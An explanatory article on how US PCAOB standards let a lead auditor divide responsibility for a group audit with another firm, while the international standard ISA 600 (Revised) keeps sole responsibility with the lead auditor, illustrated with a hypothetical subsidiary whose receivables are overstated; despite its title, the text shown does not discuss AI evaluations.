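# Dividing or Assuming Responsibility for a Group Audit, and What It Means for Layered AI Evaluations

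## Group audits and the question of who answers for them

An audit is an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's accounts. The company's managers prepare the accounts and stay responsible for them. The auditor tests the accounts and gives a short written opinion on whether they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results. That phrase comes from the model reports in *AS 1206*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies with publicly traded securities in the United States.

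The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high degree of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change what a sensible reader would decide. The auditor examines evidence "on a test basis", checking samples rather than every invoice. A wrong opinion therefore does not by itself prove a bad audit, because even a careful firm can miss a material misstatement.

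Large businesses are usually groups, in which a parent company owns other companies, called subsidiaries. The parent's shareholders want one set of accounts for the whole group, as though it were a single company. The parent's accountants produce it by consolidation, adding the subsidiaries' figures to the parent's, line by line, and then removing whatever exists only because the group consists of separate companies. If one subsidiary sells goods to another for 20 million, the seller has booked revenue but the group has sold nothing to outsiders, so the accountants remove the sale and any part of the price that the buyer still owes. They also adjust for subsidiaries that close their books on a different date or follow different accounting policies. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the group-audit standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board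 (IAASB), warns that these adjustments may bypass the usual computer systems and their controls.

A group uses the equity method to account for a company that it influences but does not control. It records its share of that company's profit and net assets, but not the company's individual sales and debts. The IAASB's definition of consolidation includes this method, so a group audit can extend to a company that the parent does not control.

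Any part of the group whose figures enter the combined accounts is a component. The firm that signs the opinion on those accounts is the lead auditor, and a different firm that audits a component is an other auditor. (The IAASB's terms are "group auditor" and "component auditor".)

### Subsidiary B

Suppose a group has revenue of 1,000 million and assets of 2,000 million. A firm other than the lead auditor audits one of its companies, Subsidiary B, which accounts for 220 million of the revenue and 400 million of the assets. B's receivables, the money its customers owe it, are overstated by 30 million, perhaps because some customers cannot pay or some of the sales never took place.

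Thirty million is 7.5 percent of B's assets and only 1.5 percent of the group's. But a write-off of that size comes out of profit, which is normally far smaller than assets. In this example, the amount is large enough to mislead readers of the group accounts.

Consolidation does not expose the error. B's customers are outside the group, so no sister company's books contain an entry that conflicts with B's claim on them. The lead auditor can check every consolidation adjustment and find each one correct, and the 30 million will still be in the group accounts. To find the error, somebody has to go through B's own records or write to B's customers.

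### Why a second firm is there

The lead auditor could in principle do that work itself, and for some subsidiaries it does, but another firm is often better placed. The IAASB mentions other auditors' closer knowledge of local law, business practice, language and culture, and the difficulty of covering a group that operates in many places at once. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published new PCAOB rules on the subject in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, which links the growing use of other auditors to the globalisation of business. The notice also describes some enforcement cases in which the partner in charge could not speak, read or write the language of the foreign staff whose work needed supervision.

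Local law is often the simplest reason. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) explains that the duty to have a subsidiary's accounts audited comes from local law, and that the lead auditor doesn't report on the subsidiary unless the subsidiary separately engages it. B may therefore have its own auditor and audit opinion, whatever the group decides. Repeating all that work would be wasteful, and the IAASB allows the lead auditor to use it if satisfied that it suits the group audit. Local law can also make the group audit harder, for instance by forbidding the other auditor to send its working papers abroad.

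The second firm may share the lead auditor's name, because the big accounting brands are networks of legally separate firms. The lead auditor must still supervise the second firm's work. In *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, SEC staff reported continuing shortcomings in how lead auditors plan, supervise and evaluate other auditors' work, including work by firms in the same network.

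A company may also keep its own auditor because the group has no power to replace that auditor. A parent with a 30 percent stake may have little say over who audits the investee, and the investee may decline to give the parent's auditor access to its books. A subsidiary that the group buys late in the year poses a milder version of the problem, since its existing auditor may have done much of the year's work before the lead auditor got involved.

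### The choice

Under United States rules, the lead auditor has two ways of dealing with a component that another firm audits. The first is to supervise the other firm, which means telling it which risks to look for and reviewing its planned procedures and results. The lead auditor then signs an opinion on the whole group without mentioning the other firm, and takes sole responsibility for that opinion, whoever did the work.

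The lead auditor can instead make reference to the other firm's audit. It then states in its report that another firm audited B and that its opinion, as it relates to B, is based on that firm's report. The lead auditor does not supervise the audit of B, and each firm is responsible for the part it audited. This arrangement is called divided responsibility, and the other firm is called the referred-to auditor. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, a referred-to auditor is not part of the team that carries out the group audit, whereas a supervised other auditor is.

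The lead auditor makes this choice component by component, and can supervise one firm while dividing responsibility with another in the same audit. A firm ordinarily cannot act as lead auditor if referred-to auditors cover more than half of the group's assets or revenue. B, at 20 percent of assets and 22 percent of revenue, is well below that limit.

The international standard rules out the second course by barring the lead auditor from referring to another auditor in its report unless law or regulation requires it.

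The main difference between the US rule and the international standard is that only the US rule lets a lead auditor divide responsibility for a group audit with another firm. Practice differs less. By the SEC's figures, lead auditors use the US option in only about 40 audits of public companies a year. An American lead auditor that uses another firm will usually supervise it and answer for the whole opinion, much as a lead auditor under the international standard must.

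The difference is clearest when an investee refuses to give the lead auditor access. With the option, the lead auditor can make reference to the investee's own auditor, provided that firm meets the conditions. Without it, the lead auditor must find other evidence. The IAASB suggests asking the parent to use any access rights in its investment agreement, questioning the parent's representatives on the investee's board, or working from the investee's published audited accounts. If these do not provide enough evidence, the lead auditor has to modify its opinion. Removing the option therefore does not guarantee closer supervision when access is refused, and may lead to an audit based on weaker evidence or to a modified opinion.

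### Checking, naming and liability

"Who is responsible for B?" covers at least three questions: who, if anyone, checks the other auditor's work, whose name readers of the accounts see, and who is liable, meaning that an injured investor can sue them or a regulator can punish them if the opinion proves wrong. Sole responsibility and divided responsibility each settle all three at once, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

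A lead auditor can name another firm without any change in liability. Since 2017, American lead auditors have had to file a regulatory form, separate from the audit report, that discloses the other firms that took part in an audit. The Center for Audit Quality's *Form AP, Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants* (2016) explains that the form covers each firm that contributed 5 percent or more of the audit hours and lists audits with divided responsibility under a separate heading. An investor can learn from the form that another firm audited B, but the lead auditor still answers for B. Even the international prohibition allows a reference to another firm in the audit report where the law requires one, but the lead auditor must add that the reference does not diminish its own responsibility.

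Under the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, which the board has since withdrawn, a lead auditor could also take full responsibility for another auditor's work without supervising that auditor as it would its own staff. The lead auditor had to inquire into the other firm's reputation and independence and obtain certain documents, such as a list of significant risks and the firm's responses to them. It only had to consider visiting the other auditor or reading its audit programme. The PCAOB's 2022 rules removed this option, so a lead auditor must now either supervise the other auditor or divide responsibility with it.

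A lead auditor can be penalised for missing a breach at another firm, even in a part of the group that the lead auditor did not audit itself. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, describes a ruling in which the UK's Financial Reporting Council fined one of the four largest accounting firms, and the partner in charge of the audit, because they had failed to notice a breach of ethical standards at a different firm. That firm audited an associate, a company in which the group held an interest. The regulator did not criticise the quality of the audit work.

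Under the IAASB's standards, the other auditor is still responsible for its own findings, and the lead auditor's firm is responsible for the group opinion. If the other auditor also signed an opinion on B's separate accounts, people who relied on that opinion may have a claim against that auditor, depending on local law. An auditing standard can set what the lead auditor must do and put in its report, but courts and regulators largely decide how much each firm pays after a failure.

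Separating supervision, naming and liability matters because evidence about one may not apply to the others. If investors trusted a group's accounts less after reading that a second firm audited B, that would be evidence about the effect of naming. It would not show whether the lead auditor reviews B's receivables more closely when it alone can be sued. A rule can also set each of the three independently. It could require the lead auditor to supervise the other auditor, name it in the report and still remain liable for the whole audit.

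### Qualified opinions and joint audits

A sentence beginning "We did not audit" is meant to show that responsibility is divided, though readers may take it for a warning. The old PCAOB standard stated outright that a reference to another auditor only indicates this division and is not a qualification of the opinion.

An auditor gives a qualified opinion when it objects to something in the accounts or could not get enough evidence about it, and it tells readers that the accounts are fair except for that matter. If the lead auditor qualified its opinion over B for lack of evidence, it would give no assurance on B's 400 million of assets. If it instead made reference to the other firm's report, its opinion would still cover the whole group and would rely on that report for B. Under the current PCAOB standard, a lead auditor that cannot divide responsibility, for example because it doubts the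 other firm's competence, can qualify its opinion, do the necessary work on B itself, disclaim an opinion, or resign.

A lead auditor working under the international standard may mention another auditor in a qualified report if it needs to explain why evidence is missing, for example because that firm could not finish its work. The mention does not transfer any responsibility to that firm, though it can look like a reference that does.

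In a joint audit, two firms sign one opinion on the group accounts. Each signs for the whole group, however they divide the fieldwork. Under the IAASB's standards, the two partners in charge jointly fill the role of one, so the two firms in effect act together as lead auditor. If a third firm audits B, they face the same problem as a lead auditor working alone.

For the 30 million in B's receivables, the problem is who is likely to catch the misstatement. The IAASB describes the risk in a group audit as having two layers: the other auditor may miss a misstatement in the component, and the lead auditor may then miss it too. Supervision gives the lead auditor a chance to catch what the other auditor missed. If the lead auditor makes reference instead, it doesn't review the work on B's own books, and detection depends on how carefully the referred-to auditor works, knowing that readers will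 see its name and that it must answer for B itself. How supervision affects the other auditor's care is harder to guess. A firm that expects a review may take more care because someone will read its papers, or less because someone else will sign.

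## How United States rules let a lead auditor divide responsibility

If the lead auditor makes reference to another firm's audit of Subsidiary B, nobody at the lead auditor's firm has to look at B's receivables. The PCAOB's AS 1206 sets out what the lead auditor must do before it can sign an opinion that covers B this way. The SEC approved the standard in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2022), and it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024.

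### Steps before dividing

The lead auditor, in coordination with the referred-to auditor, must make sure that somebody tests how B's figures enter the group accounts. The PCAOB gives trade between group companies as an example of what to test. As the PCAOB explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Planning and Supervision of Audits* (2022), the referred-to auditor's job does not usually include checking that the parent's accountants have removed such trade from the group total.

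The lead auditor must also tell the referred-to auditor in writing that it plans to divide responsibility. B's auditor may have taken B on as an ordinary local client and may not want the obligations that come with taking part in an American public company's audit, including the public filing of its report. The notice gives B's auditor a chance to find out what those obligations are.

In return, the referred-to auditor must state in writing that it is independent under PCAOB and SEC rules and that it holds the licence local law requires for the work. An auditor is independent if it has no ties to the client that could bias it, such as shareholdings or certain consulting contracts. A firm that meets its home country's independence rules may still fail the American ones.

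Even with those statements in hand, the lead auditor may divide responsibility only if four conditions hold:

- The referred-to auditor has represented that it carried out its audit and issued its report under PCAOB standards.
- The lead auditor has determined, from questions to the firm and from whatever else it learned during the audit, that the firm is familiar with the relevant accounting rules, PCAOB standards and SEC reporting requirements.
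- The firm has registered with the PCAOB, if it played a substantial role in the group audit or if B is itself a public company, broker or dealer.
- If B keeps its accounts under different accounting rules from the group's, one of the two firms has audited the conversion, and the lead auditor's report identifies which.

The requirement to follow PCAOB standards can be demanding for a foreign firm, because an audit of B that met only local standards does not qualify, even if it was done well. The familiarity test is milder. The PCAOB changed "knows" the requirements in an earlier draft to "is familiar with" them, because the lead auditor neither supervises the referred-to auditor nor takes responsibility for its audit.

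The condition on conversion deals with a gap in earlier practice. If B reports under international accounting rules and the group under American ones, someone has to convert B's figures, which can introduce errors. The PCAOB's staff searched annual reports filed in the year to April 2022 and found 38 opinions with divided responsibility. In three of them, the group and the component used different accounting rules, and none of the three filings identified the firm that had audited the conversion. The board first proposed forbidding divided responsibility in such cases, then decided to require disclosure of which firm audited the conversion. One commenter objected that readers might mistake this disclosure for a disclaimer by the lead auditor. The board replied that the report would clearly identify the responsible firm and that the board could inspect and discipline both firms.

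A firm must also audit enough of the group itself to serve as lead auditor. Under AS 2101, the partner in charge considers how important the parts that the firm audits are to the group, and how risky they are compared with the parts that others audit. Together, all referred-to auditors may ordinarily audit no more than 50 percent of the group's assets or revenue. Two more subsidiaries of B's size, each with its own referred-to auditor, would bring the total to 60 percent of assets.

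Firms that the lead auditor supervises do not count towards that limit. When audits picked for PCAOB inspection involved other auditors, those auditors covered on average between a third and a half of the company's assets and revenue (Center for Audit Quality, 2024).

A lead auditor that cannot divide responsibility must do the audit work on B itself, depart from a clean opinion, or resign. If it departs from a clean opinion, it must give its reasons, and if it qualifies the opinion, it must also disclose how much of the group accounts the qualification covers. Doing the work itself may be difficult when division was most attractive. For example, a lead auditor that planned to make reference to the other firm because it had no access to B's books cannot easily audit those books once it doubts that firm.

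### What the report tells readers

A lead auditor that divides responsibility must do so openly. Its report has to name the referred-to auditor, refer to that firm's report both when describing the scope of the audit and when giving the opinion, and disclose the size of the part that the firm audited, in money or as a percentage. For Subsidiary B, a paragraph modelled on the PCAOB's samples would run roughly as follows:

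> We did not audit the accounts of Subsidiary B, which represent 20 percent of the group's total assets and 22 percent of its total revenue. Firm ABC audited those accounts and has given us its report. Our opinion, as far as it concerns the amounts included for Subsidiary B, is based solely on Firm ABC's report.

The current samples leave blanks for the percentages of assets at two year-ends and of revenue in three years, so a reader can see whether the group's dependence on the other firm is growing.

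When the lead auditor writes "based solely on the report", it concedes that it has no evidence of its own about B's figures. It has not written to B's customers or read the working papers of anyone who did.

The concession covers only the amounts that B contributes, so the lead auditor is still responsible for its work on the consolidation. Its opinion still covers the whole group, and in the samples the lead auditor states that its own audits and Firm ABC's report together provide "a reasonable basis" for that opinion. The lead auditor is therefore still vouching for something about B, that Firm ABC's report is good enough to rely on. Its evidence for this comes largely from Firm ABC. The lead auditor relies on the firm's written statements to establish that the firm is independent, is licensed and used PCAOB standards, and partly on the firm's answers to questions to establish that it knows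 the rules.

If Firm ABC has objected to something in B's accounts, the lead auditor's report must mention the objection and what became of it, unless the matter is "clearly trivial" to the group accounts. Suppose Firm ABC qualified its opinion on B because it could not get enough evidence about 30 million of receivables. That amount is not clearly trivial, so the lead auditor would have to mention the qualification. The same duty applies to explanatory language, such as a paragraph drawing attention to doubts about whether a company can stay in business. This disclosure covers only problems that Firm ABC found and reported, so it does not protect readers of the group accounts against problems the firm missed.

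Many American lead auditors also give an opinion on internal control, the company's procedures for preventing and detecting errors in its accounts. A lead auditor can refer to another firm in its report on the accounts but not in its report on controls. This may happen when the other firm audits an investee accounted for under the equity method, because the audit of the group's controls does not have to cover the investee's controls.

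### What supervision would require

Under divided responsibility, each firm supervises only its own staff. A lead auditor that takes sole responsibility must do far more under the PCAOB's AS 2101, which covers planning, and *AS 1201*, which covers supervision.

| Matter | Lead auditor divides responsibility | Lead auditor supervises B's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Obtains a written statement that the firm is independent | Learns how well the firm knows and has applied the rules; reviews written statements on its policies, its ties to the client and its compliance; asks for updates |
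| Competence | Determines that the firm is familiar with the relevant rules | Looks into the skill and industry experience of staff who help to plan or supervise; obtains a written statement that the whole team can do its tasks |
| Risks in B | Has no duty under AS 1206 to brief the firm on them | Informs the firm in writing of the risks to the group accounts that are associated with B |
| Size of error that matters | Leaves this to the firm for its own audit | Gives the firm a limit for B in writing |
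| Planned tests | Has no duty to review them | Reviews a written description and tells the firm of any changes needed |
| Working papers | Has no duty to review them | Specifies papers for review and decides whether the audit needs more evidence |

To supervise the work on B's receivables, the lead auditor might start by writing to B's auditor that receivables could be overstated because customers may be unable to pay, and that errors in B's accounts must stay below, say, 8 million. B's auditor replies with a plan to contact 40 customers. The lead auditor asks it to contact more and to check which customers paid after the year-end. After the work is done, B's auditor states in writing whether it followed the instructions and explains any departures. The lead auditor then reads the papers it requested, talks to B's auditor, and decides whether the evidence is enough. At several points in this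 exchange, the lead auditor could notice that the tests were too limited to find a 30 million error.

The lead auditor does not have to read everything. How closely it supervises depends on the kind of work, the risk of misstatement and the ability of the people doing it. Some commenters on the draft rules doubted that a lead auditor is always the best judge of risks in a distant subsidiary. The PCAOB agreed that local auditors may spot risks that the lead auditor has missed, and it wanted the two firms to exchange information. The local auditors' written statements are reliable only if those auditors are competent and honest. In a disciplinary case that the PCAOB settled in 2018, other auditors had failed to respond adequately to a known significant risk and had misrepresented their work to the lead auditor.

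Some audits have several layers of other auditors. In the PCAOB's example, an American firm is the lead auditor, a British firm audits the group's European operations, and a German firm audits a business within those operations. The lead auditor may ask the British firm to help supervise the German one. The lead auditor must then evaluate how well the British firm does this, and remains responsible for supervising the entire audit. It doesn't usually have to repeat the British firm's checks, but may need to discuss them or look at either firm's documents.

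One commenter wanted the lead auditor to be able to let the British firm decide how closely to supervise the German one. The PCAOB rejected the idea because the new rules were meant to involve lead auditors more. Another commenter proposed that the lead auditor obtain written assurance from the British firm that it had supervised as agreed. The PCAOB rejected this too, because an assurance alone might not contain enough information, particularly where risks were high. It does accept a similar assurance from a referred-to auditor, for whose work the lead auditor does not take responsibility. That firm's statement that it followed PCAOB standards satisfies one of the conditions for dividing responsibility.

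The Center for Audit Quality expected the new supervision duties to increase effort and cost, especially where the other auditor belongs to a different network. That should make dividing responsibility more attractive, but it remains rare. The *Journal of Accountancy* reports that 26 percent of all public company audits in 2021 used several firms, as did 68 percent of audits of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That year, lead auditors disclosed only 36 audits with divided responsibility.

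### Naming firms on Form AP

A lead auditor that supervises B's auditor will usually leave that firm out of its report, but the firm's name may still appear on Form AP. The lead auditor files the form within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing, or within 10 days if that filing is a registration statement, which a company files before selling new securities.

For the form, the lead auditor measures supervised firms' participation in hours. PCAOB staff guidance updated in 2021 gives the example of a 3,990-hour audit. The American lead auditor accounts for 2,850 hours, its French affiliate for 540, its Chinese affiliate for 400, its Italian affiliate for 125 and its German affiliate for 75. The lead auditor names the French and Chinese firms and gives their shares, 13.5 and 10 percent. The Italian and German firms are each below the 5 percent threshold, so the form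 shows only the number of these smaller firms and their combined share.

The lead auditor lists a referred-to auditor in a different part of the form, however small its role. The lead auditor leaves that firm's hours out of the total and instead reports how much the firm audited, such as 20 percent of assets. This percentage isn't comparable to a percentage of hours, because a firm might cover 20 percent of a group's assets in 8 percent of the hours if the component is simple, or in far more if it is difficult.

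The lead auditor can also name supervised firms in the audit report itself. It must then state that it is responsible for their work, and it may not use any wording that plays this responsibility down. If it includes information on other firms, it must cover all those that the form covers, so it cannot single out B's auditor. An American audit report may therefore name a second firm in two different situations. A lead auditor that writes that it did not audit B has divided responsibility, while one that writes that it is responsible for the listed firms' work has kept responsibility and is only disclosing who took part.

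### Filing, consent and liability

When a lead auditor divides responsibility by relying on another firm's work and referring to it, Rule 2-05 of Regulation S-X, part of the SEC's rules on financial statements, requires the company to file the other firm's report. Investors can then read what Firm ABC wrote about B, including any reservations, instead of depending on the lead auditor's summary. The rule does not apply when the lead auditor uses another firm's work without referring to it.

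The consequences are greater when the company sells new securities. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the sale if the registration statement contained a material misstatement. Buyers can also sue an accountant that agreed to be named in the statement as having certified part of it, but only over that part. They do not have to prove that the accountant was careless, but the accountant can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the figures were true.

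An accountant must agree to be in this position, because Section 7 of the same Act requires the company to file the accountant's written consent. If the registration statement includes Firm ABC's report on B, the company needs consent from both Firm ABC and the lead auditor. A small foreign firm that audited B for a modest fee may hesitate to accept liability to American investors, and its refusal could delay the sale. This is one reason early written notice of the plan to divide responsibility matters.

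Suppose Firm ABC does consent, and the 30 million then comes to light. Buyers can sue Firm ABC over its report on B. The lead auditor can point to the words "based solely on the report" and argue that it never certified B's figures. If the lead auditor had taken sole responsibility, it could not have argued this, because its certificate would have covered B like any other part of the group. In that case, Firm ABC would have had no report of its own in the registration statement, so buyers ordinarily could not have sued it as an expert under Section 11.

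Form AP is not part of the registration statement, so a firm named only on the form does not have to give consent. The PCAOB considered this when it chose a separate form for the names of participating firms. If the lead auditor instead names a supervised firm in the audit report, and the report goes into a registration statement, the company may need that firm's consent too. Where a firm's name appears can therefore affect whether the firm is liable under American securities law.

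### The old standard and later changes

American auditors have divided responsibility for decades. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, included paragraphs on using other auditors' work in a 1963 codification and issued a fuller statement in 1971. The PCAOB took over the resulting standard in 2003 and later renumbered it AS 1205. The standard called the lead auditor the "principal auditor".

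The 20 and 22 percent figures in the example of Subsidiary B come from the sample report in AS 1205. That report referred only to "other auditors". Readers could usually find the name by searching the company's filings, because Rule 2-05 already required the company to file the other firm's report. But if there were several other auditors, the lead auditor could combine their shares, and its report would not show how much each had audited. AS 1206 requires the lead auditor's report to give the name and share of each referred-to auditor.

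The old standard also gave examples of when a lead auditor might make reference, such as when it found reviewing the other firm's work impracticable or when the component was large. AS 1206 has no such list. Any lead auditor that meets its conditions may make reference, without showing that supervision was impossible. The PCAOB kept this option mainly because some companies might otherwise find no firm able to give an opinion on their accounts.

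The new standard is stricter in several ways. AS 1206 requires a written statement on independence, which AS 1205 listed only among the things a lead auditor's inquiries "may include". The PCAOB also lowered the threshold for passing on another firm's objections. Previously, a lead auditor could leave a qualification of B's accounts out of its report if the matter was not material to the group and the other firm's report did not appear alongside its own. It can now do so only if the matter is clearly trivial, a much smaller category.

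The old standard was stricter in one respect, because it required the lead auditor to inquire into the other firm's professional reputation whether or not the lead auditor made reference to that firm. The PCAOB suggested asking professional bodies, other accountants, or bankers and other lenders. It considered these inquiries ordinarily unnecessary if the lead auditor already knew the firm's standing and the firm practised mainly in the United States. AS 1206 has no separate requirement to ask third parties about a referred-to auditor's reputation. For a little-known foreign firm, this removes one of the few sources of information besides the firm itself.

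The PCAOB has since revised some of the rules around AS 1206, but apparently not AS 1206 itself. Its list of standards, as of January 2026, showed a new version of AS 2101 taking effect on 15 December 2026 and no new date for AS 1206. The new version of AS 2101 keeps the test for serving as lead auditor, including the 50 percent limit. Changes to the Form AP instructions are due the same day. The PCAOB had postponed them together with QC 1000, its new standard on how accounting firms control the quality of their work. In June 2026 it proposed narrow amendments to QC 1000, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), and as of September the date had not changed.

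It is not yet known how well the 2024 rules work. In *What Was Changed*, its summary of the rules, the PCAOB says it will study their effect through data, surveys and interviews, and expects to report no earlier than 2026. In describing the study, it mentions audits that involve other auditors, but not the few with divided responsibility.

### Private companies and governments

AS 1206 applies to audits under PCAOB standards, which are mainly audits of public companies. Auditors of private companies follow the AICPA's standards, and auditors of state and local governments generally do too, often with further government requirements. The AICPA's standards also let the lead auditor divide responsibility, as an observer from the AICPA's standard-setting board confirmed at meetings of a PCAOB advisory group in 2016 and 2017.

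The AICPA's rules on group audits are in AU-C 600, a section of its standards. Dividing responsibility suits governments because a state's accounts may include a public university, a housing authority and a water utility, each with its own board and auditor. The state's auditor can make reference to those firms and need not supervise them all. AU-C 600 does not require the state's auditor to name them. To name one, it needs that firm's permission and must present the firm's report with its own. Readers of a city's or a private group's accounts may therefore still see only the phrase "other auditors", as readers of public companies' accounts did under AS 1205.

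The AICPA has rewritten the section in Statement on Auditing Standards No. 149 (SAS 149). The new text keeps the option to divide responsibility and adopts the term "referred-to auditor" to distinguish a firm the lead auditor makes reference to from a component auditor whose work the lead auditor directs and reviews. SAS 149 applies to audits of group accounts for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026. It will first apply to calendar-year groups in the audit of their 2026 accounts, and to governments with June year-ends in the audit of their accounts for the year ending June 2027.

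## How the international standard keeps responsibility with the lead auditor

Under ISA 600 (Revised), a lead auditor cannot tell readers that Firm ABC audited Subsidiary B and that the lead auditor's opinion on B relies on Firm ABC's report. The standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023, so it first applied to calendar-year groups in the audit of their 2024 accounts.

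### What the report may contain

Under paragraph 53, the lead auditor's report "shall not refer to a component auditor, unless required by law or regulation". If law or regulation requires a reference, the lead auditor must indicate in the report that the reference "does not diminish" the responsibility of the partner in charge, or that partner's firm, for the group audit opinion.

Suppose a country's listing rules obliged the lead auditor to name every firm that took part. A passage on B that satisfied paragraph 53 might run:

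> As the listing rules require, we state that Firm ABC carried out audit work on Subsidiary B. This reference does not diminish our responsibility for the opinion on the group accounts.

The lead auditor must also accept responsibility explicitly. ISA 700 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard on audit reports, gives the wording: "We remain solely responsible for our audit opinion." An American lead auditor that divides responsibility uses "solely" to limit its own responsibility, writing that its opinion on B is based solely on Firm ABC's report.

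In the same part of the report, the lead auditor states that it is responsible for the direction, supervision and review of the work done for the group audit. Before 2022, the wording was "performance" instead of "review". "Review" is more accurate when another firm does the fieldwork.

### The other auditor as part of the team

The lead auditor could hardly answer for B without a say over the work there. The IAASB gives it that say by treating other auditors who work on a component for the group audit as part of the engagement team, the people who carry out the audit. The IAASB's *ISA 220 Fact Sheet Engagement Team* includes in this team people from firms outside the lead auditor's network, as well as the partner's own staff.

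Once Firm ABC's staff join the team, they come under ISA 220 (Revised), the standard on managing the quality of an individual audit. The partner in charge of the group audit, or lead partner, is responsible for directing and supervising them and reviewing their work. In an audit with thirty subsidiaries, no partner can do all of this personally. The IAASB's *Quality Management and Group Audits* explains that the partner may assign direction, supervision and review to other team members, who may in turn assign tasks to others. The partner remains responsible overall for the quality of the audit.

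The lead partner cannot delegate some duties. The XRB, New Zealand's standard setter for accounting and auditing, explains how to identify them. If a requirement says the partner "shall take responsibility for" a task, someone else may carry it out. Otherwise, the partner must do it personally, but may use information from others. So the lead partner can delegate the supervision of Firm ABC but must personally determine whether Firm ABC is competent. The lead partner must also personally evaluate how uncorrected errors and missing evidence affect the group opinion.

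According to the XRB's *Introduction to ISA 220 (Revised)*, the partner must have been personally involved enough to have a basis for taking overall responsibility. A partner who signed for B after only exchanging a few emails with Firm ABC would breach the standard even if B's figures were right. This requirement rules out the unsupervised reliance that the PCAOB's old AS 1205 allowed.

At the planning stage, the lead partner has to evaluate whether the lead auditor will be able to involve itself enough in the other auditor's work. The lead auditor also asks the other auditor to confirm that it will cooperate. If the partner has serious concerns about the other auditor's cooperation or competence, the lead auditor must obtain its evidence on B without that firm. If the weakness is less serious, such as limited knowledge of B's industry, the lead auditor needs to be more closely involved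 in the other auditor's work. Closer involvement cannot make up for a breach of independence, and the lead auditor cannot use the other auditor's work at all unless that firm has properly resolved the breach.

### Subsidiary B from instructions to opinion

The lead auditor first decides how much work B needs. It can ask for tests of all of B's accounts, tests of particular balances, or a few specific procedures. Auditors used to sort components into "significant" and "non-significant", but the revised standard replaces these categories with an assessment of risk, as ICAEW's *Group auditing* (2026) explains for the UK version.

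Sole responsibility can therefore mean less work at B than divided responsibility, under which Firm ABC has to audit B's accounts as a whole and report on them. Suppose the lead auditor thought that B's only serious risk was in its inventory and didn't ask Firm ABC to do any work on receivables. The lead auditor would still have to test receivables somewhere in the group, because auditors must test every material balance whatever the risk, but those tests might include little of B's balance. Firm ABC might find the 30 million anyway if local law required an audit of B's own accounts, but the lead auditor would then depend on Firm ABC to pass on what it found.

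If the lead auditor instead sees the risk and asks Firm ABC to test B's receivables, it must give the firm a limit for errors in B, called component performance materiality. If errors totalling 15 million would be material to the group, the lead auditor might plan its group-wide tests around a limit of 11 million and set 8 million for B. The margins allow for errors that are tolerable in each subsidiary but too large in total. A lower limit usually leads to more testing, but it makes little difference to the 30 million, which would exceed any sensible limit that Firm ABC set for itself.

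At six other points, the lead auditor has a chance to catch the error, or to make sure that Firm ABC does, that dividing responsibility would not have given it:

1. When the lead partner assesses Firm ABC's competence, the evidence can include published inspection reports and the experience of colleagues who have worked with the firm. If inspectors had criticised Firm ABC's testing of receivables, the lead auditor could send its own staff to test B's.
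2. The two firms exchange what they know about risk. The lead auditor may know that the group rewards B's managers for sales growth, and Firm ABC that B's largest customers are struggling. Together these facts point to receivables that B may never collect.
3. In areas of higher risk, the lead auditor evaluates the tests that Firm ABC has designed and how it carries them out. If Firm ABC plans to write only to B's twenty largest customers, the lead auditor may notice that smaller ones owe most of the overdue money.
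4. Firm ABC reports the errors it found above a very low threshold, whether or not B corrected them, along with any signs of bias among B's managers. Suppose it found 4 million of bad debts and judged them too small to affect its own opinion on B. Under divided responsibility, the lead auditor might never hear of them. Here it does, and it can ask whether B has more debts like these.
5. The lead auditor decides how much more of Firm ABC's working papers to read. The papers might show that half of B's customers never replied and that Firm ABC accepted B's own invoices as proof instead.
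6. Before signing, the lead auditor evaluates whether the evidence is enough. If the work on B falls short, it decides what further tests to do and whether Firm ABC or its own staff will do them.

The lead auditor must also confirm that the figures Firm ABC tested match those in the group accounts. This check would not expose the error, because both include the 30 million.

How much these chances help depends on how the lead auditor uses them. It may decide that it doesn't need to read more of Firm ABC's papers. The IAASB accepts that a summary memorandum can sometimes be enough, for example when the lead auditor asked only for specific procedures. A lead auditor that reads only the memorandum has at least set the tests, but it knows little about B beyond what Firm ABC chose to write.

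The lead auditor's chances to catch a problem also tend to fail together. If an honest firm tested too little, a reviewer can spot the gap in its papers. But a firm that invented customers' replies could mislead the lead auditor at the third, fourth, fifth and sixth points.

Staff also have to know the rules. Jez Williams, who trains auditors at the firm Apex, told ICAEW that its guidance on the revised UK standard seemed slow to reach front-line staff, even at mid-sized firms whose technical teams knew of it. This is one trainer's view, but it matters because front-line staff would read Firm ABC's papers.

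The lead auditor must sometimes pass information on as well as receive it. Suppose it learns from another subsidiary that B's largest customer is close to bankruptcy, and B's managers may not know. If Firm ABC is also giving an opinion on B's own accounts, the lead auditor must ask the group's managers to inform B's. If they refuse and the group's board does not settle the matter, the lead auditor considers advising Firm ABC to hold back its opinion on B until the matter is settled. Confidentiality rules may limit what the lead auditor can tell the firm.

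### When an investee's auditor refuses access

The standard is hardest to apply to a company that the group does not control. Suppose the group also owns 30 percent of Company C and carries the stake at 90 million. C's auditor refuses to show its files to the lead auditor. The lead auditor cannot refer to that firm in its report to divide responsibility, so it needs its own evidence.

C's auditor does not become part of the engagement team, because the team includes only people who do work for the group audit. The auditor's signed report on C is outside evidence, like C's published accounts or share price.

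The lead partner should anticipate restrictions on access, because before accepting or continuing an audit the partner must determine whether the lead auditor can reasonably expect to obtain enough evidence. The IAASB suggests asking at that stage about access to companies accounted for under the equity method. A restriction that appears later does not reduce the amount of evidence required.

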